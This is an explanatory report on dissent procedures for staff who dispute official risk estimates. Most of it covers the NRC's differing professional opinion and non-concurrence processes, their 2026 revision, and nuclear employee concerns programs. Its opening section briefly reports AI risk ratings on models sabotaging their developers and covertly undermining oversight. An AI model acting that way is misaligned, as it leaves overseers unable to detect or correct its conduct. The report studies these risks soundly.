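# Formal Dissent Channels for Staff Who Disagree with Official Risk Estimates

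## What a dissent channel is and why it matters for a risk estimate

A dissent channel is a formal procedure for staff who disagree with their organisation's official position. It puts the disagreement on record, sends it for review and requires an answer. The US State Department has had one since 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has one called the differing professional opinion (DPO) program for its engineers, lawyers and other specialists. The same need has recently arisen in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, now publish risk reports in which they state and defend a judgment of the risk from their models. In 2024, a group of current and former employees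 of such companies asked in an open letter for protected ways to raise concerns about risk.

### Official risk estimates

An official risk estimate is the probability, rating or finding of acceptable risk that an organisation adopts as its own position. In nuclear power it is often a number that engineers calculate by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and how likely the safety systems are to fail in response, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in damage. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, and emergency cooling fails in one of every thousand such losses. That sequence contributes 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A hundred such reactors would have about one accident of this kind a century.

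AI companies mostly express their risk estimates in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* rated the risk of sabotage by Claude models "very low but not negligible", and the risk that they would help someone make novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". By September, incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less confident about misalignment, the problem of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". Readers cannot tell from these words whether the estimated probability doubled or rose a hundredfold.

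A differing view is any technical, legal or policy judgment by a staff member that departs from the organisation's position. It may concern a single input to a risk estimate, even when the estimate is a verbal rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, analyses the rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*. Anthropic splits the main risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors, most of which it rates in words such as "low" or "somewhat low". Much of the case for the rating depends on a claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. If that claim is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence that there is none. An employee could reject only this claim and reach a very different rating.

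### Disagreement, wrongdoing, danger and grievance

People often confuse four kinds of complaint that need different handling. An engineer at the plant with the emergency cooling system could make any of them.

| What the engineer reports | What someone has to find out | Suitable channel |
|---|---|---|
| The official figure for cooling failure is too low | Whether the analysis is sound | A dissent channel with expert reviewers |
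| A colleague signed for a pump test that nobody ran | What happened, and which rule it broke | A compliance office, inspector general or regulator |
| The pumps meet every regulation, and a flood would still drown them | Whether the danger is real, and how urgent | A safety concerns office or the regulator |
| A manager took the engineer off the project for speaking up | Why the manager did it | A grievance procedure or reprisal investigation |

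The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates professional dissent from grievances and misconduct allegations. Its directive on differing professional opinions (DPOs) defines a DPO as a position that differs from an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission (NRC, 2023). The NRC sends grievances to personnel procedures. Allegations of fraud, misconduct or reprisal go to its inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints from government employees. The State Department made a similar distinction in the 1998 text of its *Foreign Affairs Manual*, which reserved the Dissent Channel for substantive foreign policy and did not allow staff to use it for unrelated personnel or management issues.

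Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation. It covers the missing pump test and the pumps that would flood. It need not involve technical disagreement, since everyone at the plant may agree that the rules required the test. But the engineer who thinks the cooling figure is too low may be accusing nobody, because the analysts who produced it may have followed every procedure with care. If the organisation handles this engineer as a whistleblower, an investigator will look for a violation, find none and close the file without changing the figure. The opposite mistake, which is just as bad, is that a panel of engineers could spend months on pump reliability when somebody should have checked who was in the building on the day of the test.

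A danger that breaks no rule is especially easy to overlook, because an inspector who asks only about violations will not find it and there may be no official estimate to dispute. Some organisations explicitly allow reports of such dangers. An older personnel volume of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* listed "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately from violations of law among the allegations the inspector general could take up. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an allegations program for the plants it regulates. The program's staff assess each report for safety significance and must respond immediately to an overriding safety issue. Nuclear plants and sites also have employee concerns programs, which are offices outside the normal chain of command that take and investigate workers' safety concerns. These channels matter most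 where there are few rules, as has been the case in much of AI.

One dispute can produce all four complaints, and using one channel should not close the others. NRC employees have the right to take a safety concern to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, whether or not they file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

The procedure also depends on timing. The NRC reserves the DPO for positions it has already adopted. An employee who objects to a draft uses non-concurrence, a written refusal to agree to the document.

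### What a channel has to do

Readers can judge any dissent channel by six functions: a written record, review by people who did not make the estimate, a duty to answer with reasons, appeal, protection from reprisal, and disclosure.

Most workplace disagreement is never written down, and much of it doesn't need to be. The NRC recommends that staff talk first, and it doesn't require notes of those talks. But if an engineer drops an objection after two unrecorded conversations, nobody can tell later whether the analysts had a good reply or the engineer got tired of arguing. A useful record identifies the disputed position, gives the reasons against it and describes what could happen if the organisation is wrong.

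The people who made an estimate know it best, but they also have the most to lose if it is wrong, so there is a case for having others review it. Reviewers can be more or less independent, from a colleague on another team to a panel of outsiders, but greater independence tends to mean less expertise. In a small field, the few people who understand a model well enough to criticise it may be the people who built it.

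State Department rules, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, promise dissenters "serious, high-level review, and response". A response could be just a note of thanks, but one that gives reasons is more useful, because the dissenter learns which premise the reviewers rejected and a later reader can compare that premise with what happened. Reasons also make an appeal possible, because someone more senior, who did not make the first decision, has an argument to examine. An appeal can correct a manager's mistake about the dissent that would otherwise be final.

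Reprisal, or retaliation, means harming an employee for raising a concern or a differing view. A rule against it is necessary but may not be enough, because staff can stay silent if they expect punishment, even if nobody has ever been punished. The perception that an organisation discourages or punishes concerns is usually called a chilling effect. Hiding the employee's identity helps. With a confidential report, someone knows who made it and protects the name, while with an anonymous report, nobody knows. Anonymity protects the employee better but makes technical review harder, because reviewers may have no way to ask the author for clarification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a confidential differing professional opinion (DPO) through a manager who acts as go-between, but does not accept anonymous ones.

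Organisations differ most over disclosure. The State Department treated dissent messages, and who wrote them, as a highly sensitive part of its internal deliberations. An NRC employee can ask the agency to consider publishing the file once the case closes. Secrecy may well make diplomats franker, but it leaves outsiders with little information. The Congressional Research Service had difficulty even counting the messages, though the public record suggests there are only a few each year.

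None of these functions requires the organisation to agree with the dissenter. The NRC expects employees whose DPO is rejected to carry out their assigned work under the final decision. The share of dissents that succeed is therefore a poor measure of a channel, because reviewers who reject weak objections for good reasons have done their job.

### Ten assessors and one number

Suppose ten specialists estimate the yearly probability of a severe accident at the plant. Nine of them say 1 in 10,000. The tenth thinks a flood that cuts the outside power would often reach the emergency pumps too, so cooling would fail in 1 in 10 such floods instead of 1 in 1,000. With a 1 in 10 chance of such a flood each year, the tenth specialist's estimate is 1 in 100. The organisation needs a single figure, and it could get one in several ordinary ways.

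| Method | All ten views | Tenth view missing |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0001^0.9 × 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.00016 | 0.0001 |
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.00109 | 0.0001 |

The median is the middle value, and one outlier cannot move it here, however extreme. The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so it rises by about 60%. The arithmetic mean rises to almost eleven times its previous value, and the tenth assessor alone accounts for 92% of it. The arithmetic mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each of the ten assessors is equally likely to have the true probability. The median and geometric mean give an extreme view less influence, which helps if extreme views are usually wrong.

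The choice of method can change a decision. Suppose the organisation must build a flood wall if the yearly probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is just over that line and the other two figures are well under it. But if the tenth assessor mentioned the flood in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, every method gives 0.0001 and the choice seems not to matter. The managers think the assessors all agreed, when their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. They have also lost the reason for the disagreement, which is more useful than the number because someone could have checked it by measuring how high the pumps stand above the river.

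The tenth assessor could still be wrong, since the sums would come out the same if the assessor had misplaced a decimal point. But a vote of nine to one does not settle the question, because if all nine used the same flood model, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion.

Operating experience can help a manager judge between the two views. Suppose closely comparable plants have run for 500 reactor-years without a severe accident. If the true rate is 0.01 a year, as in the tenth view, the chance of such a record is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it is 0.0001, as in the majority's view, the chance is about 95%. Suppose the manager initially gave the tenth view a 10% chance of being right and the majority's 90%. By Bayes' rule, the manager should now give the tenth view less than 0.1%. For a new design with only five reactor-years of operation, the same calculation lowers the 10%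 only to 9.6%. The manager then has to judge the argument about the flood on its merits, which is possible only if someone has kept a record of it.

Verbal ratings leave even less room for dissent than numerical ones. Nine ratings of "very low" and one of "high" have a median but no mean, so the organisation will probably publish the majority's rating.

### The cost of review

Reviewing dissents takes specialists away from other work and can delay decisions, and most dissents may be wrong. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, made part of this case in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). He said that staff use the agency's formal processes for differing views about ten times a year or fewer, against thousands of decisions, that the agency has been "pretty slow" to resolve them, and that many of the issues are "not all that safety significant".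 The NRC had aimed to decide each differing professional opinion (DPO) within 135 business days, more than six months, and sometimes missed that target. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days.

The pressure came partly from Congress, which told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear energy, to keep the effect of a differing opinion on decisions and schedules in proportion to the opinion's safety significance. The process had also come up at a June 2025 workshop whose participants included former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), one of the workshop's four sessions dealt with improving the DPO process, concurrence and dealings with the agency's lawyers.

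King spoke as a senior manager at an agency under orders to work faster, and the remark is an opinion about how much the disputes mattered, not a count of how many dissenters were right. A dissenter can also be right about something minor. Ten cases a year seems a light load for an agency with a few thousand employees, but a single case can still delay a licence or a repair that would make a plant safer.

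It is hard to match the effort spent on a dissent to the stakes. If a manager gives the tenth assessor only a 5% chance of being right, the accident probability still comes to about 0.0006 a year, six times the majority's figure. But if that were enough to justify a full review, anyone could get a full review by naming a large enough number. Had the tenth assessor said 1 in 2, the arithmetic mean would have jumped to 0.05 with no new evidence. The organisation has to read each dissenter's reasons before it knows which dissents deserve months of work, and it may well spend most of that reading time on people who are mistaken.

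## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written procedures for differing views

The NRC drafted a policy on dissent in the late 1970s and adopted its first formal procedure in 1980. By 1999 the procedure had two stages. Staff first filed an informal "differing professional view", and anyone dissatisfied with the answer could then file a formal differing professional opinion (DPO). In 2004 the agency merged the two into a single DPO process with a right of appeal, and it revised the rules again in 2015 and 2023. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, as quoted in Nuclear News, still used the older name when it directed the agency to consider updating its "Differing Professional Views or Opinions process".

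Management Directive 10.159, which the NRC issued in July 2023, gives the fullest account of how a DPO works. The agency cut the time goals sharply in March 2026, but that change is hard to judge without knowing the longer procedure. Suppose the dispute over the flooded pumps reaches the NRC. An engineer there reads a signed evaluation in which colleagues estimate that emergency cooling would fail in 1 of every 1,000 floods, and thinks it would fail in 1 of every 10.

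### Filing a DPO

The engineer has to start by talking, either to a supervisor or to the managers responsible for the evaluation. The NRC sets no time limit for these talks, and it drops the requirement if circumstances made them impossible. If the talks fail, the engineer fills in a form with:

- the agency's existing position, when the agency adopted it and which document contains it
- the engineer's own view, its significance for safety or security, the likely consequences if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives
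- a rating of high, medium or low for each of three things: the need for prompt action, the safety significance and the complexity of the issue
- any decision pending before the Commission (the five commissioners who head the agency) that the issue could affect
- who took part in the informal talks, and roughly when
- the expertise that reviewers will need and, if the engineer wishes, the names of possible reviewers in order of preference
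- whether the engineer wants managers to consider publishing the file.

In a differing professional opinion (DPO), the engineer has to identify the evaluation, explain why its estimate of 1 in 1,000 is wrong and propose an alternative, such as a survey of the site. A general complaint that the agency takes floods too lightly isn't enough. The NRC also asks staff to use job titles instead of names and to avoid derogatory remarks. Staff can prepare a DPO during working hours, but they have to agree on the amount of time with their supervisor, who may have already rejected the objection.

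The agency's differing views program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement then screen the form, which they aim to finish within 10 business days. They can refuse a case if the position is still a draft, if the commissioners are already reviewing the issue, or if the issue belongs under another procedure, such as a grievance, union bargaining or a misconduct investigation. They can also refuse an issue that the agency has dealt with before, unless the engineer has significant new information. The program manager must explain a refusal and suggest other routes, but the directive does not provide a way to appeal it.

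Almost all NRC employees can file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Contractors can too, but they cannot appeal. Commissioners and staff whose appointments involve confidential or policy-making work cannot file one. A lawyer who represents the agency in a legal proceeding cannot file a DPO on the matters in dispute there, but the agency's other lawyers can.

The 2023 directive added a shortcut called rapid resolution, which the NRC had introduced for non-concurrences three years earlier. The program manager typically arranges a meeting between the engineer and the senior official who would decide the case, and they have about 10 business days to find an answer. The case closes only if the engineer accepts the answer and withdraws the DPO. An official who completely agrees with the engineer can use this route to skip the full review.

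Resolving a case quickly can save months, but it skews the public record because the NRC keeps the files of withdrawn cases for internal use. If the official admitted at the first meeting that the flood figure was wrong, outsiders would probably never see the file. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often the agency rejects a dissent.

### Panel, decision and appeal

If there is no quick agreement, the program manager has 10 business days to set up a review panel in consultation with the engineer, the deciding official and the director of enforcement. The panel normally has three members, including one from the engineer's list if there is one. The chair is a senior manager or senior adviser, normally from another office, and cannot be the engineer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The other members should have no authority over the engineer. As far as possible, nobody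 on the panel should have helped form the disputed position.

These rules make the panel independent of the evaluation but not of the agency, since all its members are NRC staff. They can seek outside help on specialised questions from bodies such as a national laboratory or the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the commissioners. The engineer chooses only one of the three members, but this gives the panel at least one person whom the engineer trusts to understand the argument.

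The panel's first task is to write a short summary of the issues and get the engineer to agree to it. Without this step, reviewers could easily answer a simpler question than the engineer's. They might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the pumps comply with every flood regulation, without addressing the 1 in 1,000 figure. But the agreed summary also limits the review. If the engineer later notices that the flood would also reach the fuel tanks, the panel can consider this only if the director of enforcement and the deciding official approve. Otherwise the engineer has to raise it informally or file again. The NRC tells panels to ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives.

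The panel has 75 business days to examine records, interview people and write its report. The engineer should receive a copy. The report does not bind the official who makes the decision. That official is normally the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy.

There is a reasonable case for letting the office head decide, since he or she is accountable for the plant's safety review and will have to carry out any correction, while the panel members will return to their ordinary jobs. But the office head may also have approved the evaluation, and reversing it could be embarrassing or expensive. The written record offers some protection, because the decision, due within 30 business days, must explain the reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to understand them. The file will also show whether the office head ruled against the engineer after the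 panel had agreed with the engineer.

A differing professional opinion (DPO) doesn't automatically suspend the position it challenges. If the DPO appears to involve an immediate danger to the public, senior officials should act at once. Otherwise, the position stays in force during the review. If the decision on the DPO requires further work, the responsible manager sets completion dates and keeps the engineer who submitted it informed of progress.

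An engineer dissatisfied with the decision has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision and cannot raise new issues. The official who made the decision defends it in writing. The executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, then decides the appeal. For offices that report directly to the commissioners, the commissioners decide it. No new panel is needed, and the appeal decision is final.

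| Step in the 2023 directive | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | 10 |
| Forming the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Whole DPO** | **135** |
| **Whole appeal, from the day of filing** | **77** |

The five steps add up to 135 days, so one late step makes the whole case late unless another step finishes early. Even if everyone met every goal, an engineer who took the full 15 days to appeal would wait 227 business days, or about eleven months, for a final answer. The NRC described these figures as goals, which the director of enforcement could extend for a DPO, and warned against "a schedule-driven process" that ignored how significant or complex an issue was.

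### Names and files

An engineer who fears the consequences of filing a differing professional opinion (DPO) can give an unsigned form to the program manager, or to any NRC manager who agrees to act as a surrogate. The surrogate submits the form and carries questions and answers between the engineer and the reviewers. The NRC does not guarantee secrecy, partly because anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. In a small specialty, colleagues may also recognise whose argument it is.

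The surrogate keeps the rest of the procedure workable, because somebody has to confirm that the informal talks took place, comment on the summary of issues and decide whether to appeal. Reviewers cannot ask an unknown author to do these things, which is probably why the NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs. It may refer them to its investigators, its inspector general or the adviser who handles safety allegations. This is a good reason for not accepting them but not a conclusive one, since the panel can already proceed on the form alone if a known submitter fails to comment on the summary within 10 business days. A panel could treat a clearly written anonymous DPO the same way, though it would risk misunderstanding it.

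The NRC keeps the file of a completed case for 30 years, including the form, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers. The program manager posts closed cases on an internal website. Submitters can ask for the file to be made public and for their names to be removed, but the official who decided the DPO has the final say on which parts to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers if necessary. This is a weak point in the design, because the office head whose position the submitter challenged can control both the decision and what outsiders read about it.

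When senior staff send the commissioners a document connected with a differing professional opinion (DPO), they must include the DPO file. When the NRC seeks public comment on a document that is the subject of a published DPO, the official notice must mention the DPO. Submitters can discuss an open case at a public meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards if they coordinate with their managers first.

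### Non-concurrence

An engineer who sees the flood evaluation while it is still a draft can instead use the non-concurrence process, set out in Management Directive 10.158 (NRC, 2020). Many NRC documents pass through concurrence, in which the relevant staff record their agreement before a manager signs. The document's author, those listed for concurrence, and people assigned to contribute to the document or review it have the right to refuse in writing. Other employees can ask managers for permission to take part, but contractors cannot use the process.

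The engineer explains the objection on a form, ideally within 5 business days of announcing it, and may request a written evaluation. The engineer's supervisor reads the form and may add comments or join the non-concurrence. The case then goes to an approver, normally the senior executive one level above the manager who will sign the document. The approver gathers views and drafts the evaluation, or appoints a coordinator to do so.

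No independent panel reviews the objection, but everyone on the concurrence list receives the document again with the objection and the response, and colleagues who had already agreed can withdraw their agreement. This is an advantage over a differing professional opinion (DPO). If nine specialists have each approved a draft on the assumption that cooling almost never fails, they can read the tenth's reasons for objecting before the risk estimate becomes official.

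| | Non-concurrence (2020 rules) | DPO (2023 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A draft in concurrence | An adopted position |
| Who can file | Mainly staff who work on the draft | Almost all employees, and contractors |
| Who reviews it | A coordinator chosen by the approver | A panel, normally of three |
| Who decides | Normally the senior executive above the signer | Normally the head of the office or region |
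| Effect on the document | It normally waits | It stays in force |
| Time | Set by the document's schedule | 135 business days, as a goal |
| If the employee still disagrees | A DPO once the document is out | An appeal |

A non-concurrence normally delays the document until the review is complete, which gives an employee more leverage than a DPO does. It also exposes the employee to more pressure, because colleagues with deadlines know who is holding up the work. The NRC tells managers not to hold employees accountable for such delays and to adjust the schedule where they can. In rare cases, the manager can sign the document before the review is complete, after coordinating with the director of enforcement.

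Employees can also ask to have their names taken off the concurrence list. The NRC deletes the name from the document but doesn't treat the request as a non-concurrence, so the employee gets no review or written answer. The supervisor is supposed to tell the signer about the disagreement, but someone who read only the finished document wouldn't know that a specialist had declined to support it.

If an employee starts a non-concurrence and is later persuaded, the document itself does not show the objection. The agency still keeps the form, so a later reader can see what the objection was and how colleagues answered it.

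### The March 2026 revision

Pressure for a faster procedure came from several sources. The ADVANCE Act demanded proportion to safety significance but set no deadline, at least in the wording that Nuclear News quoted. An October 2025 report by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, made much the same recommendation. It urged the NRC to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them, to scale its responses to safety significance, and to communicate better. It also recommended clarifying the role of the agency's lawyers.

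Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and set 18-month deadlines for reviews of reactor designs (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, so one that delayed the final document by that long could use up nearly a sixth of the roughly 375 business days available.

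The NRC introduced its revised program on March 6, 2026. Nuclear News reported these new goals:

| | Before | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days (historical duration) | 11 to 15 business days |
| DPO | 135 business days (goal, sometimes missed) | 11 to 21 business days |

The agency expects to save time in three ways. A new screening tool ranks each issue by its safety significance, and the NRC will spend more resources on the issues that rank higher. Staff will check whether the agency has already addressed an issue and, if so, will not review it again. The people who handle a case will work only on that case until they finish, instead of adding it to their normal workload as they did in the past.

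The check for repeated issues has a precedent in the 2023 directive, which excluded them unless there was significant new information and set up a "Tiger Team", a pool of experts who could advise on whether an issue was a repeat. A stricter check could save effort when somebody files the same complaint twice. It could also do harm if a screener treats a flood argument as a repeat because it concerns the same pumps as an earlier one, even though it rests on a newly measured river level.

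Having panel members work full time on each case is probably the best part of the reform. If they had been giving a DPO one day a week, each would have done only 15 days of work in the 75 business days allowed for their report. Working full time, they could do the same amount in three weeks. But full-time work does not so easily shorten other steps, such as interviewing busy people, waiting for an outside laboratory or giving the engineer time to correct the summary of issues. The 2023 rules allowed up to 10 business days for that correction alone, which would take up nearly all of an 11-day review.

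Before introducing the new procedure, the NRC tested it on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87% less than the historical figure. Both were non-concurrences, which never needed a panel, so they provide little evidence that three reviewers and an office head can settle a complicated differing professional opinion (DPO) within 21 days. Two cases are also too few to show whether speed causes mistakes. Even if one dissent in twenty were both correct and serious, there would be a 90% chance (0.95²) that neither pilot case was.

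King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews would be as thorough as before, and argued that the agency should not take years to settle a minor issue. Delay can harm dissenters too. An engineer who is right about a flood risk wants the vulnerable pumps moved quickly, and a colleague may be more willing to file a dissent if the awkwardness lasts three weeks instead of most of a year.

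That argument justifies quick answers to minor disputes but is less persuasive for major ones. The longest new goal for a DPO is 21 business days, about 84% shorter than the old goal, and apparently applies even to the most significant cases. Under the 2023 rules, screening and rapid resolution alone could take 20 business days.

### Who rates the safety significance

The 2023 directive listed safety significance among the factors to consider when scheduling a case. The submitter rated it on the form, and the Tiger Team could offer a second opinion, but an accepted case normally went to a panel whatever its rating. Under the 2026 revision, the ranking helps determine how much effort a case receives, so who does the ranking and what figures they use matter far more. Nuclear News did not report who applies the ranking tool or whether the dissenter can contest the result.

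The two sides in a dispute over a risk estimate usually disagree about how significant the issue is. A screener who relies on the official flood model will see a risk of 0.0001 accidents a year, a hundredth of the engineer's figure. The issue could then get only a brief review because the screener has assumed that the engineer is wrong.

Accepting the engineer's own rating would not solve the problem, since anyone could choose "high". A better method is to ask separately how bad it would be if the engineer were right and whether the engineer's reasons are good enough to deserve a serious look. The first question is easy here, because a 1 in 100 chance of a severe accident every year would be intolerable. To answer the second, someone has to read the argument about the pumps, preferably someone from outside the office that wrote the evaluation. Screeners who consider only the reasons may dismiss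 an unlikely catastrophe, and those who consider only the severity will send every frightening claim to a full review.

The evidence for the reform has the same problem. King's low opinion of many past disputes may be correct, but managers also decided those disputes. In a fair test, independent experts would rate a sample of old cases without knowing how the NRC had resolved them.

The agency's circumstances in 2026 make independent ratings more valuable. Camacho reported that the NRC had lost more than 10% of its staff in a year, which leaves fewer specialists who could judge a colleague's work from outside. The agency had also fired King's predecessor. Two people familiar with the agency said that King and an Energy Department lawyer sat on a steering committee that was recommending regulatory reforms. Under the 2023 directive, the person in King's position makes the final decision on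 most DPO appeals. If that rule still applies, an engineer who objects to one of those reforms could end up appealing to someone who helped design it.

Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. If the officials are right, even an office head who agrees with a dissenter may not be free to change the agency's position. The White House said that dedicated, long-time experts at the NRC had produced the reforms.

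In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, gave the agency 15 days to hand over every non-concurrence and DPO related to the changes under Executive Order 14300, with management's response to each. By their count, those changes covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In their letter to the NRC's chairman, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they did not criticise the faster procedure or mention its goals. But any cases filed since March would let outsiders compare the objections with the answers and see how much reasoning the NRC gave in two or three weeks.

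## Employee concerns programs in the nuclear industry

The differing professional opinion (DPO) program serves the NRC's own staff and contractors. A mechanic at a nuclear plant who thinks the emergency pumps would fail in a flood cannot use it. The mechanic would normally tell a supervisor or file a report in the plant's corrective action program, which tracks problems until someone fixes them. An employee concerns program is for workers who don't trust those routes or have tried them without success.

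These programs are much broader than the DPO program. Workers can raise almost any safety concern, many programs also take complaints about harassment or bad management, and contractors' employees can usually take part. Workers don't have to identify an official position or write a technical argument against it. But the company runs the program and is usually the subject of the concern. The NRC also judges challenges to its own positions, but unlike the company, it doesn't lose revenue when a reactor shuts down for repairs.

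Dan Stoddard, chief nuclear officer of the utility Dominion Energy, said that every nuclear plant has an employee concerns program, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). No general NRC rule requires one.

### How a program handles a concern

Procedures differ between companies, but the one the Millstone plant in Connecticut adopted in 1997 shows the usual steps. Joseph Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, described it in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998), a paper for the commissioners.

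At intake, a trained interviewer writes down the mechanic's concern and checks the wording with the mechanic. The two may try to settle it informally, through normal channels or by mediation with the supervisor. Millstone's staff were to keep the mechanic's name confidential even if the mechanic hadn't asked. Some programs also accept anonymous reports, and the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommends finding a way to reply to the people who make them. It also warns companies against putting the program's office where everyone can see who walks in.

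The staff then triage the concern, classifying it and recommending a plan to the program's director. Somebody also has to check quickly whether the pumps can still function and whether the company must report the problem to the NRC. A concern can therefore reach the NRC even if the mechanic never contacts the agency.

Investigators from outside the mechanic's chain of command then decide whether the evidence supports the concern. As with a DPO, it is harder to keep the investigators independent and the mechanic's identity confidential when few people know the equipment.

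The program tells the mechanic what the investigators found and what the company will do. Millstone called a case "resolved" when managers had approved a plan to correct the problem, and "closed" only when the work was complete. A case can therefore be resolved before any work is done on the pumps. The NRC suggests an appeal for workers who reject the answer, which could be through the company's own differing professional opinion (DPO) process.

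Workers can go to the NRC at any time. The NRC expects them to tell the company beforehand or at the same time, but doesn't require it. But the NRC often sends allegations back to the company for a first investigation without naming the worker, as an NRC review team explained in *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (NRC (1994)). The company's concerns program may therefore investigate a case even if the worker chose to avoid the program.

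### Binding law and voluntary practice

In 1977 the NRC took the position that it could punish companies for retaliating against workers but could not compensate the workers. Congress gave the job of compensating them to the Department of Labor in 1978. The provision, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (*Employee protection*, U.S. Code), forbids employers to fire workers or otherwise discriminate against them for "protected activities", such as reporting a possible violation to the company or the NRC. The NRC's matching rule for reactor companies and their contractors, 10 CFR 50.7 (*Employee protection*, 2011), dates from 1982.

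The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarizes a 1986 letter in which the agency told Duke Power that the rule against retaliation also covers workers who report concerns only within the company. The report doesn't have to be the employer's only motive. If a manager demotes a mechanic partly for lateness and partly for complaining about pumps, that is retaliation. But raising a concern does not protect a worker from discipline for unrelated reasons.

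The NRC's definition of protected activity mostly concerns violations of nuclear law. The Department of Labor and the courts have read it broadly, but it is a better fit for an engineer who reports a skipped pump test than for one who disputes the official risk estimate.

In its 1996 policy statement, the Commission went further than the law by stating that it expects companies to maintain a safety conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The 2005 guidance adds practical advice on training, surveys and senior review of disciplinary decisions. The NRC still referred companies to that guidance in December 2025.

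| Rule or practice | Status |
|---|---|
| No retaliation for protected activity | Binding, also on contractors |
| No settlement that stops a worker from giving the NRC safety information | Binding since 1990 |
| A quality assurance program at a power reactor | Binding |
| A safety conscious work environment | Expected, but not required by regulation |
| An employee concerns program | Voluntary |
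| The practices in the 2005 guidance | Voluntary |

The rules prohibit a company from firing a mechanic for complaining, but they do not require it to have an employee concerns program. The NRC can still impose requirements on a single plant by order, as it did at Millstone.

The ban on retaliation protects workers less than they may expect. The NRC's 1994 review team pointed out that a worker whose employer would not settle faced long and expensive litigation, with no government agency to argue the case. The team worried that describing the process accurately would discourage people from using it. From 1990 to 1992, the NRC received 433 allegations of discrimination at power reactors, from 58 of the 76 sites. Workers took 196 complaints to the Department of Labor, and 76 of these ended in a settlement or a finding of discrimination. These figures don't show how common retaliation was, because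 some companies may have settled weak cases and some workers may never have complained.

### Chilling effect letters

Compensating one worker doesn't necessarily reassure the others. When the NRC concluded that discrimination might have occurred, it could send the company a chilling effect letter to ask what managers had done to keep other workers willing to raise concerns. The letter was not itself a penalty, and the NRC could send it after a Labor Department investigator's initial finding, without waiting for the litigation to end.

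The 1994 team wanted companies to adopt a "holding period", in which a worker who alleged retaliation would keep the same pay and benefits until someone had investigated. The team thought this would make most of these letters unnecessary. The Commission mentioned the idea in its 1996 policy statement but said it did not expect companies to adopt it.

The team added that even a fair dismissal can have a chilling effect if colleagues don't know the reason for it.

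### What the 1994 review found

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a review team in July 1993, after its inspector general criticised its treatment of workers who reported retaliation. For the review, NRC inspectors asked about concerns programs at 72 power plant sites and 12 nuclear fuel facilities. Nine of the plant sites and two of the fuel facilities had none. More than 85% of the plant sites with a program had formal procedures for it. But only about three-quarters of the programs were independent of line management (the ordinary chain of supervisors), and only about a third of the independent ones ever used outside consultants.

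Nearly all the plants told the worker who raised a concern what came of it, if they knew who the worker was. Fewer than a quarter publicised how they had resolved valid concerns, so other workers had little evidence that the program did anything.

The team also received more than 60 written comments and held public meetings near four plants. Many commenters distrusted the programs. Some complained that a program would receive a concern independently but then pass it straight to line management for investigation. A number believed the programs existed to identify complainers to managers. The team had sent its request for comments to about 300 people, including workers who had filed complaints and lawyers who had represented them, so the replies probably overstate how common such experiences were. The inspectors' figures probably understate the problems, because workers can be afraid to use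 a program even if its written procedures are good.

Despite these problems, the NRC team advised against making the programs compulsory. It thought that regulation could not easily secure the qualities that mattered most, such as independence, credibility and support from managers, and that a uniform design might suit some plants badly. These are fair objections to a detailed rule, but they are less persuasive against a short one that would at least have required the 11 sites without a program to set one up.

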